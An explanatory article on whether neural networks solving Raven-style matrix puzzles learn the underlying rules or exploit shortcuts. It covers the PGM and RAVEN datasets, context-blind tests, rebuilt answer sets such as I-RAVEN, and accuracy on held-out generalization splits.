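# Do neural networks that solve Raven-style matrices learn the rules or use shortcuts? How researchers check

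## Matrix puzzles, their rules, and what it means to learn a rule

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a non-verbal intelligence test that the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936. Each item shows a grid of simple drawings, usually three rows of three, with the bottom-right drawing missing. The test-taker chooses the missing drawing from a set of options, typically eight. Psychologists use the test to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

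Researchers have also trained neural networks on puzzles of this kind to find out whether networks can reason abstractly. Raven drew his matrices by hand, and there are far too few to train a network, so researchers wrote programs that generate similar puzzles in very large numbers. Some networks have outscored people on the generated puzzles. A network that scores well may have found the patterns behind the puzzles, or it may have found some easier way to the right answer.

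### Solving a puzzle with two rules

The eight visible images of a 3×3 matrix are called its context panels. Each image has attributes, such as the type, size, colour, number or position of the shapes in it. A rule is a relation that holds for an attribute across every row or every column. In the matrix below, each panel contains one grey shape, and the number gives its size on a scale from 1 to 10.

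| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| triangle, 1 | square, 2 | circle, 3 |
| circle, 3 | triangle, 4 | square, 5 |
| square, 2 | circle, 3 | ? |

The shapes in the top row have sizes 1, 2, 3 and those in the middle row have sizes 3, 4, 5, so size increases by one at each step, which researchers call a progression. The bottom row begins 2, 3, so the missing shape should have size 4. The rule applies only along rows, since the columns don't follow this order (the left one is 1, 3, 2).

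For type, the top row has a triangle, a square and a circle, and the middle row has the same three in a different order. The bottom row already has a square and a circle, so it is missing a triangle. The answer is a grey triangle of size 4.

Suppose the eight candidate answers are triangles of sizes 2, 3, 4 and 5, squares of sizes 4 and 5, and circles of sizes 3 and 4. The size rule alone leaves three candidates, the type rule alone leaves four, and only one candidate satisfies both. A blind guess at any puzzle with eight candidates is right one time in eight, so the chance level is 12.5%.

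Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* that one can in principle find a reason for choosing any of the candidate answers, and that the right answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification. Puzzles generated by a program leave less room for argument, because the correct answer is the one that fits the rules the program used.

### How PGM and RAVEN make their puzzles

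Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind built one of the two main datasets, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM). Their program writes each rule as a triple of relation, object and attribute. The five relations are progression, the logical operations AND, OR and XOR, and consistent union. With XOR on position, for example, a shape appears in the third panel wherever exactly one of the first two panels has a shape. With consistent union, the three panels take their values from a common set in any order, as the shape types do in the puzzle above. The objects are either shapes or background lines, and the attributes are size, type, colour, position and number.

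Combining these in every possible way gives 50 triples, but many make no sense. For example, line patterns such as "vertical" and "diamond" have no obvious order, so they cannot form a progression. The program keeps 29 triples, 20 for shapes and nine for lines. In this notation, the worked puzzle has the triples [progression, shape, size] and [consistent union, shape, type].

To make a puzzle, the program samples between one and four triples and picks attribute values that obey them. It also decides whether each triple runs along rows or columns, a step that the original description leaves implicit but *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (Yang, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) makes explicit. The program then fills in the attributes that no triple governs, which either stay fixed across the matrix or vary at random as a distraction, and draws the panels as pixels. After training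 on 1.2 million examples, the best network that Barrett and colleagues tested answered 78.3% of puzzles correctly without distraction and 62.6% with it.

The other dataset is RAVEN, which Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) describe in *RAVEN*. It has 70,000 puzzles, split equally among seven layouts: a single central shape, a 2×2 grid, a 3×3 grid, two shapes side by side, two shapes one above the other, one shape inside another, and a small grid inside a shape. Rules in RAVEN always run along rows, and they come in four kinds:

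- Constant: the value stays the same across the row.
- Progression: the value rises or falls by one or two at each step.
- Arithmetic: the third panel's value is the sum or the difference of the first two.
- Distribute three: every row contains the same three values, in varying order.

Every governed attribute follows one of these. Two other attributes, the rotation of a shape and whether the shapes in a panel must look alike, vary freely as noise.

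Zhang and colleagues report an average of 6.29 rules per puzzle in RAVEN, against 1.37 in PGM. Yang and colleagues inspected the generator's source code and found that number and position share a single rule, which leaves four rules for each part of a picture. Three of the seven layouts have one part and the other four have two parts with independent rules, so the average is (3 × 4 + 4 × 8) / 7, or 6.29. The comparison slightly overstates the difference between the datasets, because RAVEN's count includes attributes that never change as following a rule and PGM's does not.

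### Choosing an answer or producing one

*Abstracting Concept-Changing Rules for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrix Problems* (Shi, Li and Xue, 2023) distinguishes two ways that networks answer these puzzles. A selective solver puts each candidate into the empty place, scores the completed matrix and picks the candidate with the highest score. A generative solver predicts the missing panel first and then picks the candidate that most resembles its prediction. People use both methods. *Modeling Gestalt Visual Reasoning on the Raven's Progressive Matrices Intelligence Test* (2019) describes an experiment by Bethell-Fox, Lohman and Snow (1984) in which some test-takers worked out an answer before looking for it among the options and others tried the options one by one.

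The Wild Relation Network (WReN), which Barrett and colleagues designed for PGM, is a typical selective solver. It turns each panel into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the image. For candidate *k* it takes the eight context vectors together with the candidate's own vector and computes

s_k = f( Σ g(y, z) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of vectors y and z in that set of nine. The small network g compares two panels at a time, and another small network, f, turns the summed comparisons into a score. A softmax function then converts the eight scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training pushes up the probability of the correct candidate. It puts no direct pressure on how the network gets there.

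That freedom matters because a selective solver sees the candidates. Of the eight candidates for the worked puzzle, four are triangles, more than any other type, and three have size 4, more than any other size. A solver that never saw the matrix could find the correct answer by combining the most common type with the most common size. If a program builds all its candidate sets this way, a solver can always find the answer by counting.

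Counting would then be a shortcut, a way to get the right answers on a dataset without using the rules that generated it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a closely related definition. They define a shortcut as a strategy that succeeds on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons moved, because it had learned to classify by location rather than shape.

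A generative solver has less opportunity to count candidates because it predicts an answer before comparing it with them. Shi and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer generation. The protection is only partial, however. They also note that most generative solvers rely on extra supervision in training, which can include the wrong candidates.

### Training a network to name the rules

Another way to push a network towards the rules is to make it state them. Barrett and colleagues added an auxiliary rule loss, an extra training signal that makes the network predict which rules a puzzle contains. They encode the rules as a string of 12 bits. The positions stand, in order, for shape, line, colour, number, position, size, type, progression, XOR, OR, AND and consistent union. A triple gets a 1 in the three positions that describe it, and a puzzle with several triples gets a 1 wherever any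 of them has one. For the worked puzzle the calculation goes as follows:

- [progression, shape, size] becomes 100001010000.
- [consistent union, shape, type] becomes 100000100001.
- The label for the whole puzzle is 100001110001.

The network predicts each bit separately, and training minimises

L_total = L_target + β·L_meta-target.

Here L_target measures the error in choosing the candidate, L_meta-target measures the error in predicting the 12 bits, and β sets how much the bits count. With β at zero, the network trains on answers alone. Setting β to 10 raised WReN's accuracy on ordinary PGM test puzzles from 62.6% to 76.9%.

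The same idea failed on RAVEN. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a rule loss did not change WReN's accuracy and cut the accuracy of their own best model, an image network with a module for the layout of each picture, from 59.56% to 20.71%. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) reports that several later groups also found that the extra loss hurt accuracy on RAVEN and its variants.

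The label is a likely cause. The string 100001110001 records that the worked puzzle has a progression and a consistent union, and that they involve size and type, but not which rule applies to which attribute. A puzzle with a progression on type and a consistent union on size would get the same 12 bits. In *Multi-Label Contrastive Learning for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2020) identified this loss and proposed a longer label with one position for every possible rule. The longer label consistently gave better results than the compressed one on a version of RAVEN with rebuilt answer candidates. Compression should do more damage in RAVEN than in PGM, because RAVEN squeezes about six rules into nine bits.

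### Encoding, using and inducing a rule

"The network learned the rule" can mean at least three things. A network encodes a rule if its internal state contains information about the rule. It uses the rule if it relies on that information to reach its answers. It induces a rule if it works out one that was not in its training data. Each claim can be true while the next is false.

A network can encode the rules without using them to choose an answer. Suppose it has two branches. One examines the context panels and correctly outputs the 12-bit rule label. The other ignores the context, counts attributes among the candidates, and alone chooses the answer. Deleting the first branch would not change any answers. Training with the auxiliary rule loss could plausibly produce such a network, because the loss adds two errors that can be reduced separately, and nothing in the formula requires the answer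 to depend on the predicted rules.

WReN's results on PGM are relevant to this possibility but do not settle it. The network chose the right answer 87.4% of the time when it predicted the rule label correctly, and 34.8% of the time when it got the label wrong. This gap would be expected if the answers depended on the rules, but it could also arise because some puzzles are easier than others, which would make both outputs more likely to be right on the easier ones.

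Neuroscientists and philosophers have run into the same problem with brains. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties of an internal state: it carries information, the information is relevant to a goal, its format is one that later processing could read, and later processing acts on it. Researchers often train a simple decoder to read a piece of information from the internal state. If the decoder succeeds, the information is present in a readable format, but it may still have no effect on behaviour.

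Experiments on language support this. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that networks encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states that a property must be extractable for a model to use it, but that being extractable is not sufficient. A more direct check is to remove the information and see whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and concluded that a decoder's accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the task, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026).

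A network could contain 29 detectors, one for each PGM triple. It would find the triples that fit the complete rows or columns and pick the candidate that continues them. This network would be using rules, since disabling its detector for size progressions would cause errors on puzzles that contain them. But if the third shape's size were the product of the first two, no detector would respond and the network could only guess. Zhang and colleagues wrote a roughly similar program by hand, which scored 100% on RAVEN by counting how many rules each candidate satisfied. The program didn't discover those rules, because it was given them along with a symbolic description of every panel.

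Trained networks can show a similar pattern. In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Li (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on written descriptions of puzzles from I-RAVEN, the version of RAVEN with rebuilt candidates. The training set left out every puzzle with a progression. The transformer averaged 92.62% on the kinds of rule it had trained on and 47.00% on the omitted kind. The lower figure is still far above chance, which may reflect partial induction, but the network could also have reached it by eliminating candidates without learning the omitted rule. On puzzles with a single central shape, it predicted 96.88% of the symbols in the answer's description correctly but chose the right candidate only 45.31% of the time. Candidates often differ by just one or two symbols, so a network can get most of a panel right, rule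 out some candidates on that basis, and still miss the part that the new rule decides.

Induction comes in degrees. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a network that learns "increasing" from the number and size of shapes and then has to apply it to colour. That requires less induction than a relation with no counterpart in training. Their held-out splits, which keep chosen rules or values out of the training set, vary how far the test puzzles are from the training puzzles. Even a network that could induce any new rule in a matrix might fail at analogies in another form. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Melanie Mitchell objects that networks which do well on Raven-style puzzles after long training cannot transfer the skill to any other task. The test is supposed to measure general skills that people bring to it from elsewhere.

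Ordinary test accuracy cannot distinguish these networks. In the standard PGM test, the images are new, but every triple in the puzzles may also occur in training, so a network can succeed with a catalogue of familiar rules. If the correct answer also combines the most common attributes among the candidates, as in the worked example, a network can succeed by counting attributes. The table gives the expected result for each imaginary network under different conditions.

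| Imaginary network | New puzzles like those in training | Familiar rules, no telltale pattern | New rule, telltale pattern kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes the rules but answers by counting candidates | right | at chance | right |
| Applies a catalogue of familiar rules | right | right | mostly wrong |
| Works out new rules | right | right | right |

The last column can be misleading, because counting does not depend on which rule produced the matrix. A network that counts will pass a test on new rules as easily as one that induces them. Success on a held-out rule is therefore evidence of induction only if the answer cannot be found from the candidates alone, as it could be in the original RAVEN.

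## Solving RAVEN without looking at the puzzle

The program that generates RAVEN makes each wrong answer by copying the right answer and changing one attribute. This makes the puzzles hard to solve by reasoning, because each wrong answer breaks only one rule, and a test-taker who misses that rule cannot tell that answer from the right one. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, compare the method with an earlier generator by Wang and Su, which had 15 attributes and could change a different one in each wrong answer. RAVEN has only five, so to produce seven wrong answers it has to change some attributes more than once, with a new value each time.

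The copying also makes the shortcut of counting attributes work, because most wrong answers keep the right value of any given attribute. Kwiatkowski and Krawiec (2024), in *Learning Abstract Visual Reasoning via Task Decomposition*, illustrate this with a RAVEN puzzle that has one shape in each candidate. RAVEN's images are grey, but they show the shades as colours to make them easier to tell apart. The eight candidates have these values:

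- Type: seven squares and one triangle.
- Size: seven big shapes and one small one.
- Colour: four crimson shapes, and one each in yellow, black, red and coral.

The most common values are square, big and crimson, and the right answer is a big crimson square. The counts also show how the program built the set of answers. One wrong answer changes the type, one the size and four the colour. The seventh wrong answer must be another big crimson square, presumably in a different position, since the right answer has its square in the upper-right corner.

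Crimson appears in only half of the candidates, but it is still four times as common as any other colour. In general, if *m* of the seven wrong answers change a particular attribute, the right value appears in the other 8 − *m* candidates. Each changed value appears only once, because two wrong answers with the same change would be the same picture. The right value is therefore the most common one unless all seven wrong answers change the same attribute.

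The method also works on a second puzzle from Kwiatkowski and Krawiec, in which each candidate contains two shapes. Red is the most common colour, a pentagon and a square are the most common pair, and seven of the eight candidates have their shapes at the right edge. The correct answer is a red pentagon and a red square at the right edge.

### The context-blind test

A person can count squares and triangles, but a network receives only pixels and has to learn that counting works. To check whether it does, researchers run a context-blind test, in which they train and test a network on the eight candidate images without the context panels. If the candidates contain no clue to the answer, the network should score at the chance level of 12.5%.

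Barrett and colleagues ran this test on PGM in 2018, a year before RAVEN appeared. Hu and colleagues (2021) and Benny and colleagues (2021) later discovered RAVEN's flaw separately, according to Yang and Kunda. Networks given only the answer choices scored from just over 70% to more than 90% on RAVEN.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected results for three networks. ResNet is a standard image-recognition network. CoPINet, the Contrastive Perceptual Inference Network, has a module that compares the candidates with one another. SCL, the Scattering Compositional Learner, puts one candidate at a time into the matrix and scores the result. The table lists each network's accuracy with and without the context panels, on RAVEN and on I-RAVEN, the version with rebuilt candidates.

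| Network | RAVEN, with context | RAVEN, blind | I-RAVEN, with context | I-RAVEN, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 53.4% | 71.9% | 40.3% | 12.2% |
| CoPINet | 91.4% | 94.2% | 46.1% | 14.2% |
| SCL | 91.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 12.2% |

All three did better on RAVEN without the puzzle than with it. The difference was largest for ResNet, at 18.5 percentage points. One plausible reason is that a network that receives all 16 images has to learn that the eight context panels are unnecessary for counting, while a blind network receives only the answer choices.

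These results changed the meaning of earlier scores. A blind CoPINet scored higher on RAVEN than the regular CoPINet, whose 91.4% had looked like better-than-human reasoning because people averaged 84.4%. Among the networks in the survey that used the context, the best scored 94.1% on RAVEN, slightly below two blind networks.

Melanie Mitchell concludes in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* that the discovery casts doubt on earlier claims about RAVEN, because networks with high scores may not have been solving the task the dataset's designers intended. She describes the shortcut as a majority vote among the attributes and argues that accuracy alone can be misleading. She gives the blind ResNet's accuracy as about 90%, well above the survey's 71.9% and closer to the figure for the other two networks. Her argument holds with either number, since even 71.9% is almost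 six times the chance level.

### Rebuilding the candidates

Both groups kept RAVEN's matrices and correct answers but replaced the wrong answers. Hu and colleagues called their version Impartial-RAVEN, or I-RAVEN, and Benny and colleagues called theirs RAVEN-FAIR.

Yang and Kunda compare the three versions by drawing each set of candidates as a graph, where each candidate is a point and a line joins two candidates that differ in one attribute. They draw the original RAVEN as a star, with the right answer in the centre and a line from it to each of the seven wrong answers. This is slightly simplified, because the yellow, black, red and coral squares in the first example above differ from one another only in colour and should be joined too. But the right answer is still the only candidate joined to all the others, so a solver can identify it by finding the centre of the graph.

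I-RAVEN generates its candidates so that the right answer doesn't share more attribute values with the others than any wrong answer does. Its program chooses three attributes and picks one new value for each. It then makes every combination of the old and new values, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidates. If the right answer is a big crimson square and the new values are triangle, small and yellow, the candidates are a big square, a small square, a big triangle and a small triangle, each in both crimson and yellow.

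| Candidate | Type | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right answer) | square | big | crimson |
| 2 | square | big | yellow |
| 3 | square | small | crimson |
| 4 | square | small | yellow |
| 5 | triangle | big | crimson |
| 6 | triangle | big | yellow |
| 7 | triangle | small | crimson |
| 8 | triangle | small | yellow |

Four of the candidates are squares and four are triangles, four are big and four are small, and each colour appears four times, so no value has a majority. Each candidate in the graph has three lines, one for each attribute, so the graph is 3-regular. Here it forms a cube, with a candidate at each corner.

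The cube looks the same from every corner. If the small yellow triangle were the right answer and the new values were square, big and crimson, the program would produce the same eight pictures. The similarities among the candidates therefore give no information about which one is right.

The change also affects solvers that use the rules. In the original example, a solver that applies every rule except the one for colour still has five candidates left, because the right answer and the four recoloured squares all fit. In the I-RAVEN set it has two, because each of the three relevant rules halves the number of candidates, from eight to four to two to one. Applying only the rule for type leaves seven candidates in the original and four in I-RAVEN. Learning only some of the rules therefore helps more in I-RAVEN, so the two datasets differ in more than the shortcut.

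RAVEN-FAIR's program builds the answer choices less regularly. It starts with the right answer, then repeatedly picks a random candidate from the set so far and adds a wrong answer that differs from it in one attribute, until there are eight candidates. The lines between each candidate and the one it came from form a random tree.

A random tree has no guaranteed centre, but the right answer still tends to have more lines than average. Here is a calculation that assumes that the program is equally likely to choose any existing candidate, and that counts only the lines of the tree. The first wrong answer always comes from the right answer. The second comes from it with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on up to the seventh, with probability 1/7. The expected number of lines at the right answer is

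1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 ≈ 2.59.

The tree has seven lines with two ends each, so the eight candidates average 14/8 = 1.75 lines each. A solver could exploit the difference by picking a line at random and then choosing one of its two ends at random, which would find the right answer with probability 2.59/14, or 18.5%. Choosing the candidate with the most lines should do better.

However, a solver that relies only on the shape of the tree can be right at most half the time. The first wrong answer also has an expected 2.59 lines, because it always has a line to the right answer and then has the same chances as the right answer of producing each later candidate. Since the tree's shape doesn't distinguish the two, the solver must choose each of them equally often.

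Małkiński and Mańdziuk cite results from Benny and colleagues in which a blind ResNet scored 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR and 12.5% on I-RAVEN, and they recommend I-RAVEN for this reason. The 17.2% is below the 18.5% that the crude line-picking strategy would achieve, so the network probably found only part of the pattern.

Yang and colleagues are less concerned about a small leak. They say wrong answers have to resemble the right one, or they would be too easy to rule out, so a blind score slightly above chance is reasonable. They add that someone who sees only the answer choices for one RAVEN-FAIR puzzle gains almost nothing from the tree, but a solver that sees many puzzles could work out how the program builds its candidates and make better guesses.

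That distinction is a reason for more caution with networks than with people, since a network trains on tens of thousands of puzzles with the right answers marked. I-RAVEN also suggests that the leak is avoidable. In each puzzle, six of the seven wrong answers are still close to the right one (three differ in one attribute and three in two), but blind networks score near chance.

Mitchell doubts that even I-RAVEN is free of bias, because biases can be much harder to notice than the one a majority vote exploits. The blind CoPINet's 14.2% somewhat supports this doubt. RAVEN has 14,000 test puzzles, and guessing on that many would rarely produce a score more than 0.6 points away from 12.5%. If CoPINet's score comes from a test set of that size, it is unlikely to be luck. One possible source of bias is the values themselves. When a rule adds the first two values in a row to get the third, for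 example, high values should be right more often than low ones. The cube balances how often each value appears among the candidates, but it does not make both values equally likely to be right.

### A smaller leak in PGM

PGM's candidates contain a weaker clue. Barrett and colleagues trained a blind 50-layer ResNet that scored 22.4% on ordinary test puzzles, which makes some other results on PGM less impressive. A simple image network that received all 16 panels scored 33.0%, which is 20.5 points above chance but only 10.6 points above the blind network.

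The blind score hardly depended on how many rules a puzzle had. It was 23.6% for puzzles with one rule and between 21.2% and 23.5% for those with two, three or four. The score of WReN, which received the matrix, dropped from 68.5% on puzzles with one rule to 44.5% on puzzles with three. This makes sense, because extra rules make the matrix harder to work out, and a blind network doesn't receive the matrix.

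The kind of rule made more difference. On puzzles with one rule, the blind network scored as follows:

| Relation | Blind accuracy |
|---|---|
| OR | 30.1% |
| Consistent union | 28.0% |
| XOR | 20.2% |
| AND | 17.2% |
| Progression | 15.7% |

The blind network also did better when the rule applied to lines (27.5%) than to shapes (18.6%). The reason is hard to establish because, as Mitchell notes, Barrett and colleagues did not explain how they generated the candidates. Differences in how full the panels are do not seem to explain why the network did much worse on AND than on OR. The right answer may tend to be fuller than the wrong ones with OR, because the third panel contains everything in the first two, but it should be emptier with AND, which ought to be just as useful a clue.

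Barrett and colleagues also ran the test on the held-out splits. The blind network scored 18.4% on the interpolation split, where the training puzzles use every second value of colour and size and the test puzzles use the values in between. It scored between 11.6% and 15.0% on the other six splits. The clue therefore largely disappeared when the test puzzles differed more from the training puzzles.

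They use these scores to argue that WReN's best results on the splits do not come from a blind shortcut. The argument is convincing for interpolation, where WReN scored 64.4%. But on the split that holds out rules about line type, WReN and the blind network both scored 14.4%, so WReN's small advantage over chance on that split is not evidence that it used the matrix.

Adding the auxiliary rule loss, which required the blind network to predict the rules as well, lowered its accuracy on ordinary puzzles from 22.4% to 13.5%. The same loss had raised WReN's accuracy. The blind network probably did worse because it had little chance of working out the rules from the candidates, and the loss gave that task ten times the weight of choosing an answer.

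### From a blind score to a full network

A high score without the matrix proves that the answer candidates contain a shortcut. A network that also receives the matrix may not use that shortcut, and some designs cannot. WReN scores each candidate separately, so it cannot count how many of the others share an attribute, such as being square. It scored 14.7% on RAVEN, where a network that could count would have scored above 90%. It scored 23.8% on I-RAVEN, perhaps because partial knowledge of the rules helps more there.

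SCL also scores one completed matrix at a time. Its accuracy rose from 91.6% on RAVEN to 95.0% on I-RAVEN, so it evidently did not need the shortcut. The blind SCL must have compared the candidates with one another to reach 94.2%, since a single candidate contains no majority. A blind network can therefore use a shortcut that is unavailable to the full network of the same name.

CoPINet is more likely to use the shortcut, because it is designed to compare candidates and its accuracy was 45.3 points lower on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN. But whether a network compares candidates does not obviously explain every result. LEN, the Logic Embedding Network, extends WReN, and its accuracy was 72.9% on RAVEN and 41.4% on I-RAVEN. Some of the paired scores also come from different papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gaps.

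A more direct check is to train a network on RAVEN and then test it with I-RAVEN's candidates without retraining. The matrices and right answers are the same in both, so any change in accuracy must come from the wrong answers. If a network relied on counting, its accuracy should fall towards chance. Kwiatkowski and Krawiec ran this test on a solver that predicts the missing panel's attributes before comparing them with the candidates. Their best version scored 97.0% on RAVEN and 95.4% on I-RAVEN.

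A blind score near chance is harder to interpret than a high one, because the score depends on which network is tested. Counting would solve nearly every RAVEN puzzle, but the blind ResNet reached only 71.9%, while the blind CoPINet reached 94.2%. If ResNet had been the only network tested, the shortcut would have looked weaker than it is. A weak network could miss a subtler pattern entirely and score at chance, so chance scores from several different networks are better evidence that there is no shortcut than a chance score from one.

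The blind test also detects only shortcuts in the candidate answers. SCL's 95.0% on I-RAVEN must come largely from the matrix, since the blind version scored 12.2% there, but the matrix can contain shortcuts too. Under RAVEN's distribute-three rule, each of the three values appears three times in the completed matrix, so the missing value is the one that appears only twice in the context panels. The worked puzzle follows the same pattern. Its context has three squares, three circles and two triangles, and the answer is a triangle. A network could get this right by counting shapes across the whole matrix, without comparing rows. A blind test would not detect this shortcut, and I-RAVEN's new candidates do not prevent it.

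## Testing on rules and values absent from training

Researchers can sometimes expose a shortcut based on the matrix itself by changing the training set. A network that has learned a rule should still apply it when the values, attributes or combinations of rules are new, whereas a network that relies on a regularity in the training puzzles should fail when the test puzzles lack it.

Barrett and colleagues designed PGM for this kind of test. They divided it in eight ways, which they call regimes. Each regime has training puzzles, 20,000 validation puzzles that resemble them, and 200,000 test puzzles.

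### What each PGM split leaves out

The neutral split is the ordinary PGM test, in which only the images are new. The other seven splits keep something out of training:

- **Interpolation:** The training puzzles use every second value of size and colour, and the test puzzles use the ones in between. A network might train on a row with sizes 2, 4 and 6, then have to complete one with sizes 3, 5 and 7.
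- **Extrapolation:** The training puzzles use the lower half of the values and the test puzzles use the upper half, so a network might go from sizes 1, 2 and 3 to sizes 7, 8 and 9.
- **Held-out triples:** Seven of the 29 triples never occur in training, and every test puzzle has at least one of them. If [progression, shape, size] is held out, a network can still learn progressions from colour and number, and it can learn about size from puzzles with XOR on size. It never trains on a progression of sizes.
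- **Held-out pairs of triples:** Every puzzle has at least two triples, and training leaves out 40 of the 400 possible pairs. The worked puzzle pairs a size progression with a consistent union on shape type. If that pair is held out, a network trains on both rules but never on both in one puzzle.
- **Held-out attribute pairs:** Training leaves out four of the 20 possible pairs of attributes. If size and shape type are one of the four, no training puzzle has any rule on size together with any rule on shape type.
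- **Held-out shape colour:** No training puzzle has a rule on the colour of shapes, and every test puzzle does.
- **Held-out line type:** The same applies to the type of the background lines.

The totals are correct only if shape colour and line colour count as separate attributes. That gives five shape attributes and two line attributes, and the seven held-out triples include one for each. Seven attributes make 21 pairs, but the program never combines number with position, which leaves 20. Similarly, 29 triples make 406 pairs. Two triples involve number and three involve position, so the same restriction rules out six pairs and leaves 400.

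The splits differ in what they require of a network. A network can pass the two tests on held-out pairs by using rules it already has. The held-out triples require only a small inductive step, because the relation and the attribute are each familiar. The shape-colour and line-type splits are harder. In training, shape colour either stays fixed or varies at random, so a network benefits from ignoring it, but the answer depends on it in the test.

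### WReN's results

Barrett and colleagues ran all eight tests on the Wild Relation Network, the best of their networks on the neutral split. One part of it, the network g, compares the panels of a completed matrix in pairs, and another, f, turns the sum of these comparisons into a score. Each panel's vector includes a tag for its position in the matrix, so g can treat two neighbours in a row differently from two panels in opposite corners.

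The sum has 81 terms because it pairs each of the nine panels with every panel, including itself. Each term compares at most two panels, but a rule such as XOR relates three. The network f has to recover that relation from the sum, which may be why XOR was WReN's weakest relation, at 53.2% on puzzles with one rule.

The table gives WReN's accuracy in per cent, with and without the auxiliary rule loss.

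| Split | Validation | Test | Validation, rule loss | Test, rule loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0 | 62.6 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Interpolation | 79.0 | 64.4 | 92.3 | 67.4 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7 | 27.2 | 73.4 | 51.7 |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 63.9 | 41.9 | 74.5 | 56.3 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 80.0 | 20.1 |
| Held-out line type | 59.5 | 14.4 | 78.1 | 16.4 |
| Held-out shape colour | 59.1 | 12.5 | 85.2 | 13.0 |
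| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 17.2 | 93.6 | 15.5 |

Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing test scores between splits, because some test sets may be harder than others. They instead compare each test score with the validation score from the same split. This doesn't remove the problem completely, since the held-out puzzles could still be harder than the validation puzzles, even for a network trained on both. Harder puzzles are an unlikely explanation for WReN's test score of 14.4% when line type was held out. On the neutral split, where it had trained on lines, WReN solved 78.3% of the one-rule puzzles about lines, compared with 46.2% of those about shapes.

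WReN did better at recombining rules. Without the rule loss, it scored 41.9% on held-out pairs of triples, compared with 15.0% for the blind network, so it had not just memorised each combination as a separate pattern. Adding the rule loss raised that score by 14.4 points and the score on held-out attribute pairs by 24.5 points, but it raised the score on held-out triples by only 1.1 points and lowered the score on extrapolation. Validation accuracy rose by at least ten points in every split, so WReN did learn something from the labels about the rules it trained on, but very little of that carried over to rules absent from training.

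WReN's low score on the extrapolation split is weaker evidence about whether it learned the rules. The test puzzles have the same abstract structure as those in the interpolation split, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that WReN may have failed to perceive values outside its training range. A network that cannot tell size 8 from size 9 will fail on a size progression even if it has learned what a progression is.

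The researchers also compared the results with what people could do. Someone who can apply XOR to the colour of lines would almost certainly manage it for the colour of shapes, but might not know what XOR means for size. The researchers did not measure human accuracy because people have not practised on a million puzzles beforehand. In informal trials, people with a lot of practice could score above 80%, and newcomers often could not answer every question.

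### Later networks on the same splits

By 2020 the neutral split was close to solved. Jahrens and Martinetz (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, extended WReN and reached 98.0% accuracy. Much of the gain came from better training. Replacing dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, with a penalty on large weights raised accuracy from 62.6% to 82.3%. They also stacked three rounds of pairwise comparison. After the first round, each panel's vector includes information about the other panels, so comparing two panels can also draw on a third. With the same training otherwise, going from one round to three raised accuracy on XOR from 81.5% to 89.0%.

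Jahrens and Martinetz's new network did worse than WReN on the other splits they tried. It scored 57.8% on interpolation, compared with WReN's 64.4%, and 14.9% on extrapolation, compared with 17.2%. They had tuned the network for the neutral split and left open whether tuning it separately for the other splits would help. In their survey, Małkiński and Mańdziuk use this network as their example of how accuracy on the neutral split can be misleading.

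Two papers give results for newer networks. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, present PoNG and list published scores for six other networks. These include DRNet, which merges the outputs of two image encoders, and Slot-Abstractor, which first divides each panel into objects. Song and Yuan (2025), in *Johnny*, tested their own network with and without rule labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. PoNG's training also used rule labels, so the last column is the fairest comparison for it.

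| Split | WReN | Slot-Abstractor | DRNet | PoNG | Johnny | Johnny, rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6 | 91.5 | 99.1 | 98.1 | 97.9 | – |
| Interpolation | 64.4 | 91.6 | 83.8 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 92.2 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2 | 63.3 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 29.3 | 98.0 |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 41.9 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 97.7 | 45.1 | 98.0 |
| Held-out triples | 19.0 | 20.4 | 48.8 | 46.1 | 23.1 | 28.5 |
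| Held-out line type | 14.4 | 16.7 | 27.9 | 16.9 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Held-out shape colour | 12.5 | 14.3 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Extrapolation | 17.2 | 39.3 | 22.2 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 13.0 |

The best networks can now combine familiar rules in new ways almost perfectly. Rule labels account for nearly all of the network Johnny's improvement on these tests, where its accuracy rose from 45.1% to 98.0% on pairs of triples and from 29.3% to 98.0% on attribute pairs. The same labels raised its accuracy on held-out triples by only 5.4 percentage points.

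Song and Yuan's method may explain the difference. They list every possible rule label in advance, give each one a vector, and train the network to match a puzzle to the right vectors. They acknowledge that this works only if someone can list the rules. If the list includes the seven held-out triples, training never rewards the network for choosing them and instead pushes it towards the other labels.

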